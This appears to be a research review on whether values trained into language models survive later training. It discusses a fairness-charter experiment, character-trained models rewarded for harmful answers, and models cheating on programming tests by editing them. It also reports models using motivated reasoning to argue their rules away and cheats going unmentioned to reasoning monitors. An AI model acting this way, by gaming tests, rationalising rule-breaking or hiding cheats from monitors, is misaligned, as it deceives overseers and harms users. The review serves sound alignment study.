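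Some commercial developers build limits on conduct into training. In *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Fliggy, Alibaba's travel company, trained a price-negotiation agent with rewards that included checks against over-promising and invented facts. In a live test on 9,653 conversations, the agent completed its task 5.94 percentage points more often than an older dialogue system. This shows that an agent trained with such checks can still be a useful negotiator. Because the older system differed in many ways, the test doesn't show how much the checks reduced the agent's performance or how much dishonesty they prevented.

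*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) offers a closer comparison, though Tannenbaum runs the company that sells the agent it tests and reports no independent statistical review. The company trained the agent from Qwen3-32B on commercial conversations, giving preference to replies that had led towards a purchase. It added 34,000 examples of proper conduct, such as not inventing discounts or product claims, to about 1.65 million sales examples. On a test of following store policy and completing customer requests, the base model scored 65, and the agent scored 73 when trained with the conduct examples and 58 without them. The agent's sales score was 7.01 out of 10 with the examples and 7.13 without, a difference within the margin of error.

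If that result holds up, including a small share of examples of good conduct in sales training can keep a model's conduct from getting worse, with almost no loss of sales. But the policy test measures reliability as much as honesty, and Tannenbaum doesn't report how often the version trained without those examples misled customers. In the live trial, auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15 percent of the finished agent's turns, compared with 0.56 percent for an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Both agents worked behind the same filter for prices, discounts and policy statements, so these rates describe the whole system, and the models may have made more unsupported claims without the filter.

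## Experiments that set a fairness code against profit

In Tannenbaum's sales training, examples of proper conduct made up only about 2 percent of the data but kept the agent's conduct from getting worse. The charter experiment of Baines and colleagues suggests that the same share of examples can also make conduct worse, because with 2 percent profit-favouring examples, their model followed the charter 13 percent of the time instead of 90. This is weaker evidence of a lost disposition than it seems, since the other 98 percent of the examples did not favour fairness over profit.

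### Choosing a crew

In the experiment's invented world, an AI clerk assigns trading runs to ships' crews. Under the Qalvori Charter, a crew qualifies for a run if it is skilled enough, has completed fewer than three runs that week and has any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest since its last run, then to the crew with the most deferrals that quarter, then to the one with the lower registry rank. The charter is loosely egalitarian because it spreads work around, and it contains no rule about cost.

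The competing motive is profit. Each run pays a fixed amount, so the most profitable choice is the crew with the lowest total quote. In one example, a run of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. A crew called Kest asks for 40 coins to mobilize, 20 per sailor per day and 65 for its specialty, a total of 405. The next cheapest crew, Uvara, would cost 510. Kest is also the only crew skilled enough to qualify, so the clerk would choose Kest under either motive, and we can't tell from the choice which one the clerk followed. If Uvara's total were 350 instead, a clerk seeking profit would choose Uvara, while one following the charter would still choose Kest.

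Because the world is fictional, the models can't have learned the charter in pretraining. When the clerk breaks the charter, the extra profit goes to its employer and the clerk itself gains nothing. The experiment therefore tests a fairness code against a commercial goal and isn't a social dilemma. The clerk's situation is closer to that of a sales model than to that of a player in the prisoner's dilemma.

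### From documents to decisions

Baines and colleagues started with pretrained models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants. In midtraining, they trained some of these models on memos, incident reports, logbooks and other documents about AI clerks who follow the charter. About half the documents worked through particular cases, and the rest described the practice in general terms. The models were trained on 1 million to 1 billion tokens of these documents, counting four passes through the same text, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The researchers trained other models on documents about clerks who maximize profit, and control models on ordinary text only.

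Instruction tuning came next, with 100 million tokens of general assistant data, about a tenth of what the full Olmo 3 recipe uses after midtraining. It included no RL or reasoning training. A commercial model normally gets much more training at this stage, some of it aimed at good conduct.

Finally, the models learned the task by imitating answers to 8,192 sets of runs and crews, where each answer named only the chosen crew. In the ambiguous version, the charter and profit always led to the same crew. In the contaminated versions, the two motives led to different crews in 164 examples, and the answers to those all followed one motive. The researchers then tested the models on new cases where the motives led to different crews and the crew the charter led to cost, on average, about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew.

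### What 164 examples changed

The table gives results for GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, after training on 190 million tokens of documents. Each cell shows the percentage of decisions that followed the charter, then the percentage that maximized profit. In the remaining decisions, the model named a different crew or gave an unreadable answer.

| Documents | Before the examples | Ambiguous examples only | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
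|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 33 / 14 | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
| Neither (control) | 16 / 7 | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
| Profit | 19 / 30 | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |

Contrary examples weakened both the fairness motive and the profit motive. In the mirror treatment, the profit-trained model chose profit 46 percent of the time instead of 92 percent, so this fragility is not limited to good values.

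The profit-trained model resisted more. It still chose profit slightly more often than it chose the charter, while the control model, given the same examples, chose profit only 9 percent of the time. But in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, the mirror treatment lowered profit choices from 84 to 17 percent, close to the control's 11 percent. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the larger model's resistance could be due to chance.

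The comparison with the control also shows that the charter documents lost most, but not all, of their influence when some examples favoured profit. The documents raised charter-following by 53 percentage points when all the examples were ambiguous, and by 8 points when some favoured profit. Odds may be a fairer measure, because gaps in percentage points shrink when both rates are near zero. The documents multiplied the odds of following the charter by about 15 in the first case and about 3 in the second.

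### Whether the examples overrode a disposition

Baines and colleagues say a small amount of data overrode 190 million tokens of midtraining, but the design supports a weaker claim. Before the final stage, the charter-trained model followed the charter in only a third of the test decisions. It reached 90 percent only by combining what it had read with the ambiguous examples, so the model in the contaminated run had never followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

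The ambiguous examples also gave no information about which motive should win, because when the charter and profit both point to Kest, imitating that answer supports both motives equally. The only direct evidence came from the 164 profit examples, which were just 2 percent of the data but all favored profit. A model can learn quickly from such evidence through imitation, but not through RL.

The control model followed the charter 77 percent of the time or 5 percent, depending on which way the 164 examples pointed.

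In another run, the researchers made 80 percent of the examples ambiguous and split the rest evenly, with about 820 favouring the charter and 820 favouring profit. The documents lost most of their effect, which seems at first to contradict the explanation that contrary examples matter only as a tiebreaker, since an even split should then have left the decision to the documents. The likely reason is that the model learns by imitation and the split examples showed each motive being chosen half the time. Enough such examples will pull any model towards an even split.

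The 2 percent seems to have taught the model how to choose between fairness and profit, which the other examples left open, rather than overriding an established disposition. This is still a problem for developers who hope to teach that choice through documents. Data from real sales work will probably include at least a few cases where fairness costs money, and in this experiment a few were enough to determine how the model chose.

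Baines and colleagues also trained the charter model on examples that all favoured the charter over profit, after which it followed the charter 98 percent of the time. Training that model for profit next would have directly tested whether this behaviour lasts, but they did not do so.

### More documents and larger models

Training on more documents about the charter made models follow it more after ambiguous examples, but did little to preserve that behavior when some examples favored profit. In Gemma 3 12B, charter-following after ambiguous examples rose from 18 percent with 1 million tokens of documents to 65 percent with 50 million. When 2 percent of the examples favored profit, it stayed between 7 and 9 percent regardless of the number of document tokens, about the same as in the control models. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma reached 75 percent after 190 million tokens, but only 5 percent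 with the profit examples, compared with 10 percent for its control.

GLM-4.5-Air was the only model trained on a billion tokens of documents about the charter. This left its score on ambiguous examples almost unchanged, at 89 percent, and raised its score with profit examples from 13 to 17 percent, a difference too small to rely on with one run of each. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, the documents had no effect on behaviour in any amount tested.

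The documents' content seems to matter at least as much as their number. When the researchers replaced all the worked cases in the 12-billion-parameter model's documents with an equal amount of general description, the rate of charter-following after ambiguous examples was 37 percent instead of 65 percent, compared with 22 percent for the control. Much of the documents' effect therefore came from the worked cases, which are close to demonstrations. A document that explains why fairness matters without showing anyone acting on it may have considerably less effect.

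Later training can also weaken what a model learned from documents, even when it doesn't contradict them. In a second experiment, models read about Python 4, a fictional programming language with odd rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons. They then trained on correct programs that used four of the rules and gave no occasion to use four others. Models of every size followed the unused rules less as this training went on. A model taught a long code of conduct might lose the parts that its later training never uses, although syntax rules are very different from values.

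### The price of keeping to the charter

Baines and colleagues also varied how much more the charter's choice cost than the cheapest crew. After training on ambiguous examples, or on examples that all favoured the charter, the charter-trained GLM models followed the charter at a fairly steady rate as the extra cost rose. After training that included the profit examples, they followed it much less often as the extra cost rose.

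This suggests that the contaminated models kept some preference for the charter when following it cost little, rather than simply swapping one rule for another. The 13 percent figure therefore depends on the prices in the test, which the researchers chose so that a control model would pick each motive about equally often. With smaller price differences, the same model would look fairer.

Arithmetic errors may explain part of the pattern. The models had to name a crew immediately, without working out the totals in writing. During development, the researchers had to widen the price gaps before models could reliably identify the cheapest crew. When two quotes are close, a model that selects only for profit may choose the charter's crew by mistake.

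### RL in place of imitation

The documents had less influence when the models learned the task by RL. Baines and colleagues took the weight changes that midtraining had made to a base model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, and added them to its public chat version. They then trained the resulting model only on ambiguous cases, so the reward did not favour profit over the charter.

After imitation training, the charter-trained model was clearly more likely than its control to follow the charter. After RL without written reasoning, the gap was only 8 points, and both models chose profit more often than the charter. When the models reasoned before answering, the charter documents gave a moderate advantage before RL, and that advantage shrank slightly over 256 training steps.

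This may be because even the charter-trained model leaned towards profit before this training. It chose profit in 32 percent of test decisions and the charter in 26 percent. An ambiguous reward could have reinforced that lean, which may matter less when the model learns by imitation.

If so, payoff training may leave a model choosing profit even when the reward neither favors nor penalizes fairness, as long as the model already finds the profitable choice more often than the fair one.

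### Reciting the charter while choosing profit

The charter-trained RL model often used phrases from the charter in its written reasoning, some word for word. It used the rules to narrow down the crews and then chose the most profitable one anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

The charter-trained GLM models with and without the profit examples also endorsed the charter about equally, and they answered nearly alike on every kind of question. Both took a quiz with 14 questions on each of the charter's seven clauses. The researchers also asked them to explain how they would pick a crew, and whether they would apply similar rules elsewhere, for example to choose between two equally qualified nurses. Other questions set a fairness rule against a saving, such as whether to give the next order to a supplier whose turn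 it was or to a cheaper one.

The contaminated model did more than remember the rule, since it still tended to favour the rule over money when it discussed the hypothetical decision in the supplier question. It did not do so when it had to name a crew. The profit examples were all crew assignments, so the model's stated values may have survived because nothing in the later training addressed how it talks about fairness.

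Telling the charter-trained Gemma 3 27B to follow the charter by name produced no significant improvement. The model followed the charter more often only when the prompt included the rules themselves. Evidently, a model can recall a code on request without using it in a decision.

Kutasov and colleagues found a closer match between knowledge and conduct. Across their experimental models, those that recalled more of Claude's constitution also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less in a simulated test. But these models differed mainly in which documents they were trained on and how many, and no later training rewarded them for acting against the constitution, so the result doesn't show that recall would reveal a later change in behaviour. The match was also incomplete, because models answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves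 believe. This gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a released model.

### Model Spec Midtraining with contrary examples

The strongest case for training on documents comes from *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). Li and colleagues trained models on documents about the rules they should follow, then on examples of following them. According to Baines and colleagues, Li's team reported that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model acted harmfully in about 5 percent of simulated workplace tests after both kinds of training. The rate was 48 percent after training on the examples alone and 68 percent for the original chat model.

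Baines and colleagues measured 3 and 48 percent for the two kinds of training when they retested the released models, and 6 and 44 percent when they trained their own versions. The main claim therefore holds up well in this test. Examples of good conduct worked much better on a model that had first read about the principles behind them.

Li and colleagues also reported that the documents made models more resistant to contrary examples, but the reproduction had more mixed results. Baines and colleagues used a language model to write a harmful version of each good answer, then replaced a fixed share of the good answers with these. With documents, the Qwen2.5 model behaved harmfully 6 percent of the time when the data had no contrary examples, 31 percent when it had 2 percent, and 67 percent when it had 20 percent. The original chat model's rate was also 67 percent, so all the improvement had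 gone. The newer Qwen3-32B was more resistant and returned to its original rate of 51 percent only when 80 percent of the examples were contrary.

At every proportion of contrary examples, though, models trained on the documents behaved better than those that weren't. With 2 percent contrary examples, the Qwen2.5 model without documents reached 65 percent, and the advantage from the documents was 34 points, compared with 38 points with no contrary examples. About nine tenths of the documents' benefit therefore remained, even though the model trained on them behaved much worse than it had without contrary examples.

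In the shipping task, 98 percent of the examples didn't indicate a motive, whereas in the Qwen experiments the remaining examples demonstrated good conduct. This difference helps explain both results. The good examples probably helped the documents keep their advantage in the Qwen experiments. But they also outnumbered the contrary examples by 49 to 1, which makes the rise from 6 to 31 percent better evidence that contrary data can override good values. Both kinds of example still came in the same stage of training, so this isn't a direct test of durability either.

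The two groups' curves also disagree. Li and colleagues' graph of contrary training shows a flatter rise, but it starts at about 50 percent harmful behaviour with no contrary examples, which conflicts with the 5 percent reported elsewhere in their paper. A model that starts so close to the original rate has little room to get worse and will look robust. Baines and colleagues' curve isn't an exact repeat, because the training code and contrary data weren't public and had to be reconstructed, but its starting point agrees with the released models.

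Li and colleagues also make the more specific claim that documents change what a model infers from later examples. To test this, Baines and colleagues gave six models documents that linked a liking for cream cheese either to affordability or to America, then trained some of them on examples that expressed the liking. If the documents changed how models interpreted the examples, the two together should have shifted the models' wider attitudes by more than the sum of their separate effects. This happened clearly in 6 of 12 comparisons and marginally in one, with no reliable effect in the other five. The claim therefore appears to hold for some models and some values, but not consistently.

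### Documents followed by other kinds of training

Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits of constitutional documents lasted through RL. They trained several versions of a small Claude model, some with the documents and one without, on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. The versions with documents kept their advantage in tests of misconduct, knowledge of the constitution and general conduct. The reward favoured the same behaviour as the documents, so the experiment shows that the two can reinforce each other, but it doesn't test whether the benefits would survive contrary training. The researchers say they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that encourage cheating.

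Values learned from documents appear to hold up worse when the later reward is neutral. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. One version was trained on 340 million tokens about AI systems choosing to behave well, another on a similar amount about AI systems behaving badly, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason through mathematics, programming and other questions, with no safety training.

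On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the version trained on documents about good behaviour still did best, and the one trained on documents about bad behaviour did worst. The three versions did not differ significantly on average in tests where they acted as agents, such as programming tasks that could be passed only by cheating. In conversation, the two document-trained versions behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment, whether they described good or bad behaviour, may have made the subject more prominent to the model. The documents were stories about AI rather than a code for this model to follow, so the effects of training on a constitution might last longer.

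Training a model on documents about AI behaviour can also limit how far bad behaviour spreads from later harmful training. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used documents to teach a model that AI systems may behave badly in a special research mode, identified by an invented word, but behave well everywhere else. They then fine-tuned it to give dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, with the invented word in every prompt. When tested without that word, a 120-billion-parameter model gave dangerous advice 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model given the same fine-tuning without the documents. Misconduct on other subjects was also lower, at 17 percent compared with 41 percent.

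The protection did not carry over consistently to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Prompts that resembled those used in the harmful training brought back some of the bad behaviour, even without the invented word. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a simpler method with no special documents, in which the prompts during harmful training openly asked for harmful advice. This method reduced dangerous advice more than the documents did and was about as good at limiting the spread of bad behaviour to other subjects.

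## Experiments that reward character-trained models for breaking their rules

Khursheed and colleagues tested the order of training that Baines and colleagues left out. They taught a model a code of conduct, checked that the model had learned it, and then used RL to reward the model for breaking one of the rules. The rules concern harm, honesty and cheating rather than cooperation between players, but the experiment directly tests whether a deliberately trained disposition survives when later training rewards the opposite behavior.

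### Teaching five rules

The model was gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters. Its new constitution had five rules: avoid serious harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer six listed cheeses to six others, and favour America. The original model already followed the first three rules to some extent, but it had neither the cheese preference nor the America preference. Those two rules therefore served as markers, because any later loss of them would be easy to see.

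Character training had three stages. The researchers first trained the model on 25 million tokens of documents about an assistant that follows the rules. They then trained it to imitate about 5,100 answers, which the original model had written with the constitution in its prompt and an instruction to consult the relevant rules in its reasoning. Two fifths of the answers were to questions where one of the rules applied, and the rest were to mathematics and programming problems. Finally, the researchers trained the model with 60 steps of GRPO. On questions about the rules, an answer earned a reward only if a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated it helpful and found that it broke no rules.

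After this, the models almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company. They gave harmful answers to at most 1.4 percent of the harmful requests that the researchers would later use as a test, compared with 8.1 percent for the original model. But in simulated office scenarios, two of the three versions took harmful actions more often than the original, in 9.6 and 6.5 percent of cases compared with 2.4 percent.

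### Rewarding harmful answers

One kind of contrary RL rewarded the model for answering harmful requests phrased in a particular style, while still penalizing it for answering the same requests phrased plainly. The researchers then tested the model on 313 new requests in the rewarded style.

Halfway through the 120 training steps, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60 percent of these requests and the original model to 82 percent. By the end, the original had reached 92 percent and the character-trained models 85 to 91 percent, depending on the version.

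The character-trained models all started with a lower rate of harmful answers, so RL had fewer to reinforce. This is a more likely cause of the delay than the rule against harm. Khursheed and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with a constitution that left out the rule, and the resulting model also started with a lower rate and reached 59 percent halfway through, well within the range of the others.

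If that is the cause, the low starting rate delayed the rise surprisingly little. If we fit the earlier two-action calculation for GRPO to the original model's rise from 8 to 82 percent, it predicts that a model starting at 1.4 percent would reach only about 6 percent by the halfway point. The real models reached 60 percent. The calculation is probably wrong because it treats each request separately. The training also included borderline requests that were safe to answer, and a habit of answering those could have spread to the harmful ones.

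Another run supports this suspicion. The researchers used a different cue to mark the requests that the model should answer. In testing, the original model had given no harmful answers to requests with this cue, but after 150 steps of training it gave them to 96 percent of such requests. A score of zero before training is therefore poor evidence that RL will have nothing to reinforce.

### Cheating on faulty tests

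The other kind of contrary RL used programming environments where the model could earn the reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring, such as by editing the tests that checked its work. After 50 steps, the researchers measured cheating with ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks with tests that contradict the instructions. No honest solution can pass those tests, and the prompt told the model to stop and report any faulty ones, so every pass counts as cheating.

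On the shorter tasks, RL raised the original model's cheating rate from 3 to 38 percent. Two character-trained versions ended at 52 and 13 percent after the same RL, a difference no greater than the variation between repeated runs of the same training. After ordinary RL on bug fixing, where the model couldn't pass by editing the tests, the same two versions ended at 0.5 and 6.4 percent. The flawed reward was therefore clearly responsible for the cheating in at least the version that reached 52 percent.

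This result is weaker evidence of lost good conduct than the harmful-request result, because character training had done little to reduce cheating in the first place. The original model rarely cheated on the shorter tasks before the contrary RL. On a second set, built from real software projects, the character-trained models cheated about as often as the original from the start. The rule against gaming evaluations had changed how the models behaved in conversation, but apparently not how they behaved in this kind of work.

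### Keeping the old reward in the mix

Replaying earlier experience preserved good conduct in Brennan and colleagues' small networks through later training against that conduct. Khursheed and colleagues tried something similar by continuing to reward models for following the constitution during the RL that rewarded breaking it.

In the harmful-request experiment, the constitution judge scored every answer except those to harmful requests in the rewarded style, which considerably slowed the rise in harmful answers. In the six runs that continued to the end, 16 to 32 percent of answers were harmful halfway through and an average of 65 percent at the end. The judge slowed the rise much less in the original model, which had already reached 67 percent halfway through. Rewarding a habit during contrary training thus seems to work better for slowing its loss than for creating it.

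In the coding experiment, answers to questions about the constitution made up about a quarter of the text the model generated at each training step. The models cheated on the impossible programming tasks no less than before. But on written tasks that, like the constitution questions, needed only a single reply, they gamed the scoring 24 to 26 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent when the researchers mixed in ordinary chat instead.

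Replay probably worked better for Brennan and colleagues because it covered the disputed situations, while Khursheed and colleagues kept the old reward only for neighbouring cases. The model never received a reward for refusing a harmful request that used the rewarded style, and the constitution questions contained no long programming sessions. The researchers suggest that a larger share of such training, or training in realistic programming environments, might work better.

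This suggests that a developer training a sales model would get limited protection from general questions about honesty, and more from having the model keep practising sales conversations in which the honest answer loses the sale. Tannenbaum's conduct examples, which covered things such as invented discounts, may have helped for this reason.

### What survived

The contrary RL reduced good conduct much less in situations unlike those it covered. One test, School of Reward Hacks, consists mostly of written tasks with an openly flawed scoring rule, such as a thank-you note graded by how often it uses words like "grateful". After learning to cheat in programming, the character-trained models exploited these rules about half as often as the original model did after the same RL.

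Honesty held up similarly. On a test that pressures models to state things they believe are false, the original model lied more after being rewarded for harmful answers, while the character-trained models' rate of lying barely rose. Character training had not made the models noticeably more honest on this test beforehand, but it seems to have limited the spread of bad behaviour.

The coding RL raised the lying rate of one character-trained version from 19 to 29 percent. But ordinary bug-fixing RL raised it to 25 percent, so rewarding cheating probably caused only part of the increase.

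Neither kind of contrary RL rewarded the model for changing its two marker preferences, which concerned cheese and American companies. The cheese preference mostly survived, although it fell to 46 percent in one run. The preference for American companies often eroded, even when the researchers replaced the harmful requests with harmless ones.

Some bad behaviour also spread beyond what the training rewarded. After the harmful-request RL, every model took harmful actions more often in the office scenarios, and the comparison with harmless requests indicates that rewarding the models for breaking their rules caused this. But blatant misalignment of the kind that Betley and colleagues found after training on insecure code stayed at or below 0.5 percent in every run.

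Overall, the models almost entirely stopped following the rule they were rewarded for breaking, but they kept part of their character elsewhere. Payoff training might likewise remove most trained cooperation where the reward opposes it and leave some of it elsewhere.

### Arguing the rules away

The character-trained models usually justified breaking a rule before doing so. At the end of the harmful-request RL, 92 percent of their harmful answers followed reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34 percent for the original model. One model justified discussing an improvised blade because it was "just a small weapon", and another reasoned that a fraud request was acceptable because nobody would be physically hurt. The original model often treated such requests as ordinary problems to solve and offered no justification.

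Researchers call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model argues towards a conclusion it already favours. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, had found it in a simpler setting. They used RL to train a tendency into a model and then placed an opposing constitution in its prompt. Motivated reasoning increased steadily during training. It appeared whether the RL had favoured safe or risky choices, so it seems to result from a conflict between a trained tendency and a stated rule.

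Khursheed and colleagues conclude that their models had not forgotten the rules, which fits the earlier distinction between suppressing a behaviour and erasing the knowledge behind it. In the character-trained models, the reasoning behind about 86 percent of the most harmful answers included a judgment that the request was harmful or a question about whether to answer it, compared with about 24 percent for the original model. Part of this difference may instead come from the imitation stage, in which the models learned to consult their rules before answering. The later RL rewarded only the final answer, so this routine could continue while its conclusion changed.

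Putting the constitution in the prompt reduced harmful answers in all 12 trained models that the researchers tested, but most of the effect of the contrary RL remained, so a lack of access to the rules evidently doesn't explain it. The researchers didn't measure how much retraining it would take to restore the refusals, which would be better evidence of how much of the old disposition was left.

A developer who reads a model's reasoning during training could notice the model arguing for breaking its rules and stop the run. But Howe and Carroll found that motivated reasoning can fool the models that monitor it, and in the coding experiment character training made cheating somewhat harder to detect. On tasks from real software projects, three Claude models used as monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheats than of the original model's. The gap nearly disappeared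 on the 70 tasks where every model had cheated. The difference therefore came mostly from which tasks the character-trained models cheated on, not from their hiding the same cheats more skilfully.

Khursheed and colleagues describe an experiment by Colognese and Ward (2026), who used supervised fine-tuning to give models a pro-cheating, neutral or anti-cheating character and then applied RL that rewarded cheating. The anti-cheating models that learned to cheat showed more motivated reasoning, and more of their cheats went unmentioned in their reasoning. The unmentioned cheats seem more worrying, since a monitor that relies on the reasoning would miss them. Colognese and Ward titled their post *Character training can mitigate reward hacking, but can also make it harder to detect*, so the anti-cheating character evidently gave some protection in their setting. Their character training covered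 only cheating, the same behavior that RL later rewarded, whereas cheating was one of five subjects in the study by Khursheed and colleagues, and the models there had learned about it mainly through conversation.

### Giving reasons for the rules

A model that has been given the reason for a rule might find it harder to justify breaking it. To test this, Khursheed and colleagues wrote three versions of the constitution. The first stated only the rules. The second told the model to follow them because its constitution assigned them. The third derived them from loyalty to America. For example, it justified avoiding harm on the grounds that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American systems.

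The models did learn these reasons. When each was asked why it had chosen an American company, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution, and the model with the patriotic version cited American jobs and industry.

The reasons made little difference once the contrary RL began. At the halfway point, the three versions gave harmful answers to between 55 and 64 percent of requests, and they argued their way around the harm rule about equally often. In one setting, however, the researchers kept the constitution reward only for requests in plain form. There, the model with assigned rules gave harmful answers to 25 to 31 percent of requests halfway through, compared with 45 to 65 percent for the other two. This advantage did not appear in the other settings, so it may be specific to that mix of rewards.

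This is some evidence against the idea that explaining values makes them durable. Kutasov and colleagues found that explaining the reasons for good conduct helped it spread to new situations, and Li and colleagues found that explanations made models less likely to reinterpret their rules. Neither result came from a model that had since been rewarded for breaking those rules. However, national interest is an unusual reason not to help a criminal, and it is easy to argue that one answer wouldn't affect America's standing. A constitution that explained the harm to victims might work better. Each version also went through character training only once, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference between them.

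### Beneficial traits and bad medical advice

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found more lasting effects. The researchers wrote conversations that tested 15 traits across 12 fields such as medicine, law and business. The traits included truthfulness, openness to correction and fairness, in the sense that a standard would still look fair if the parties swapped places. The researchers replaced 5 percent of an ordinary RL data mix with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the traits.

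The new model scored higher than a model given the same amount of ordinary RL on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment and benefit. Its fairness score on the researchers' own test rose from 0.53 to 0.76. The wider gains depended on the reward. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests.

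They then fine-tuned both this model and a version from before the RL stage to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far each model's score fell.

| Test | Fall without RL | Fall after beneficial-trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

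On average, the model with beneficial-trait RL lost 0.07 points less on the two health tests and 0.26 points less on the three broader ones. It still learned to give worse medical advice, but its behavior on other subjects worsened much less.

The comparison can't show that the beneficial traits were responsible, because the baseline had no RL. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that extensive RL of any kind might make existing behaviour harder to change. Khursheed and colleagues nevertheless describe the baseline as compute-matched, meaning that it had received as much training. Jagadeesh and colleagues did use a compute-matched baseline in other tests, including one of resistance to prompts. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the average score across five health tests fell from 0.40 to 0.14 for the compute-matched model and from 0.46 to 0.34 for the model with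 beneficial-trait RL. This is better evidence that the traits themselves add some resistance, but resisting an instruction is easier than resisting a change to the weights.

### Reconciling the two studies

Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies comes from comparing different measurements. The best-known figures from Khursheed and colleagues cover the behaviour that the later training rewarded, where the protection from character training had nearly gone by the end. The closest equivalent in the OpenAI study is the pair of health tests, where the model with beneficial-trait RL still lost about four fifths as much as the baseline. On the broader tests, it lost less than a third as much. Those tests are more like the written tasks and lying test used by Khursheed and colleagues, where character training also limited the damage. Both studies therefore found that the earlier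 training gave weak protection against learning the targeted behaviour, but did more to keep the effects from spreading.

The strength of the contrary training also matters. Khursheed and colleagues deliberately made it strong by making every programming environment exploitable and rewarding fuller answers to every harmful request in the chosen style. The OpenAI result comes from a single kind of harmful fine-tuning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues call for tests with longer runs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring which pressures in RL make a trait more common. Such measurements could show how strong the pressure was on a character that survived training.

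It is less clear that the difference between imitation and reward explains much. Jagadeesh and colleagues probably taught the bad advice by imitation, although they describe it only as fine-tuning. If so, both the theory and Wang and colleagues' comparison of RL with supervised fine-tuning suggest that their model should have been more vulnerable than Khursheed and colleagues' model. Imitating bad answers does seem to produce a broad change of character more readily than reward does. Khursheed and colleagues' RL caused almost no blatant misalignment even in the original model, so character training had little of it to prevent.

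The amount of earlier training also differed. Khursheed and colleagues gave their model 60 steps of constitution RL through a small set of added weights, while the OpenAI model had a long RL run on a broad mix of tasks. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that a few steps of fine-tuning may bring out a character only shallowly, whereas RL can entrench it. They warn that RL could entrench undesirable characters too. If they are right, a model that has had long payoff training may be harder to make cooperative again than the short experiments of Tennant and colleagues suggest.

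## What ordinary later training does to cooperation and values

After a model learns good conduct, most of its later training teaches largely unrelated skills, such as answering questions, writing code or reasoning through mathematics. Unlike the profit examples in the charter experiment by Baines and colleagues, this training isn't meant to reward selfishness. It can still change a model's values, just as harmless fine-tuning data can weaken its refusals. In controlled studies, ordinary training removed anywhere from almost none to a large part of the original training's effect. Comparisons of released models also seem to show a general loss of cooperation, but much of it comes from a few models that had cooperated regardless of the payoffs.

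### Compassion for animals after two kinds of fine-tuning

Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, tested whether the subject of later training matters. They started from a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that had been midtrained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of everyday help, such as summaries, brainstorming and answers to general questions, from the public dataset Dolly, and a second copy, with the same settings, on 5,000 programming examples from the Magicoder dataset.

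Their main test, ANIMA, consists of questions that involve animals' interests, and another language model grades the answers. On the 30 English questions, the model scored 60.2 percent before fine-tuning, 35.7 percent after helpfulness training and 65.2 percent after coding training. The helpfulness-trained copy did worse than the original on 24 questions and better on one. The small gain after coding training could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 15.

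In one question, a farmer asks how to deal with several hundred wild horses that have overrun a cattle property. The helpfulness-trained model recommended culling and fencing, gave a cost per animal, and scored 0 percent. The coding-trained model also put culling first, but mentioned the ethical problems, suggested fertility control and relocation, and scored 100 percent.

The fine-tuning data were all in English, but the pattern also appeared on 84 questions in other languages. On those questions, the model scored 38.6 percent before fine-tuning, 22.9 percent after helpfulness training and 48.6 percent after coding training. Helpfulness training lowered the score by about two fifths in both sets of questions, so the change wasn't tied to particular English phrases.

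Seawell and colleagues also trained two copies with GRPO on 1,500 prompts each. On the 30 English questions, the copy trained for helpfulness scored 15.4 percent and the copy trained on coding scored 30.3 percent. Coding again lowered the score less than helpfulness training, but this time it did lower it. The two runs used different reward models to grade the answers, so the gap may come from the grading as much as from the subject.

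Seawell and colleagues attribute the lower scores to RL needing fewer examples to change a model. Alternatively, the RL models may have scored lower because they started from a model that had apparently never learned to act as an assistant, which the supervised runs taught directly. On a broader test of moral reasoning in three languages, the RL models scored 28.0 and 25.9 percent, about half what the supervised models scored, so their answers may have been worse in general.

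### What the compassion score measures

Seawell and colleagues give no score for Llama before midtraining, and they didn't fine-tune a copy that skipped midtraining, so we can't tell how much compassion the 3,000 texts added or how much of it survived. If ordinary Llama also falls from around 60 percent to 36 percent after helpfulness training, the drop is a loss of ordinary good conduct and is little evidence about trained values.

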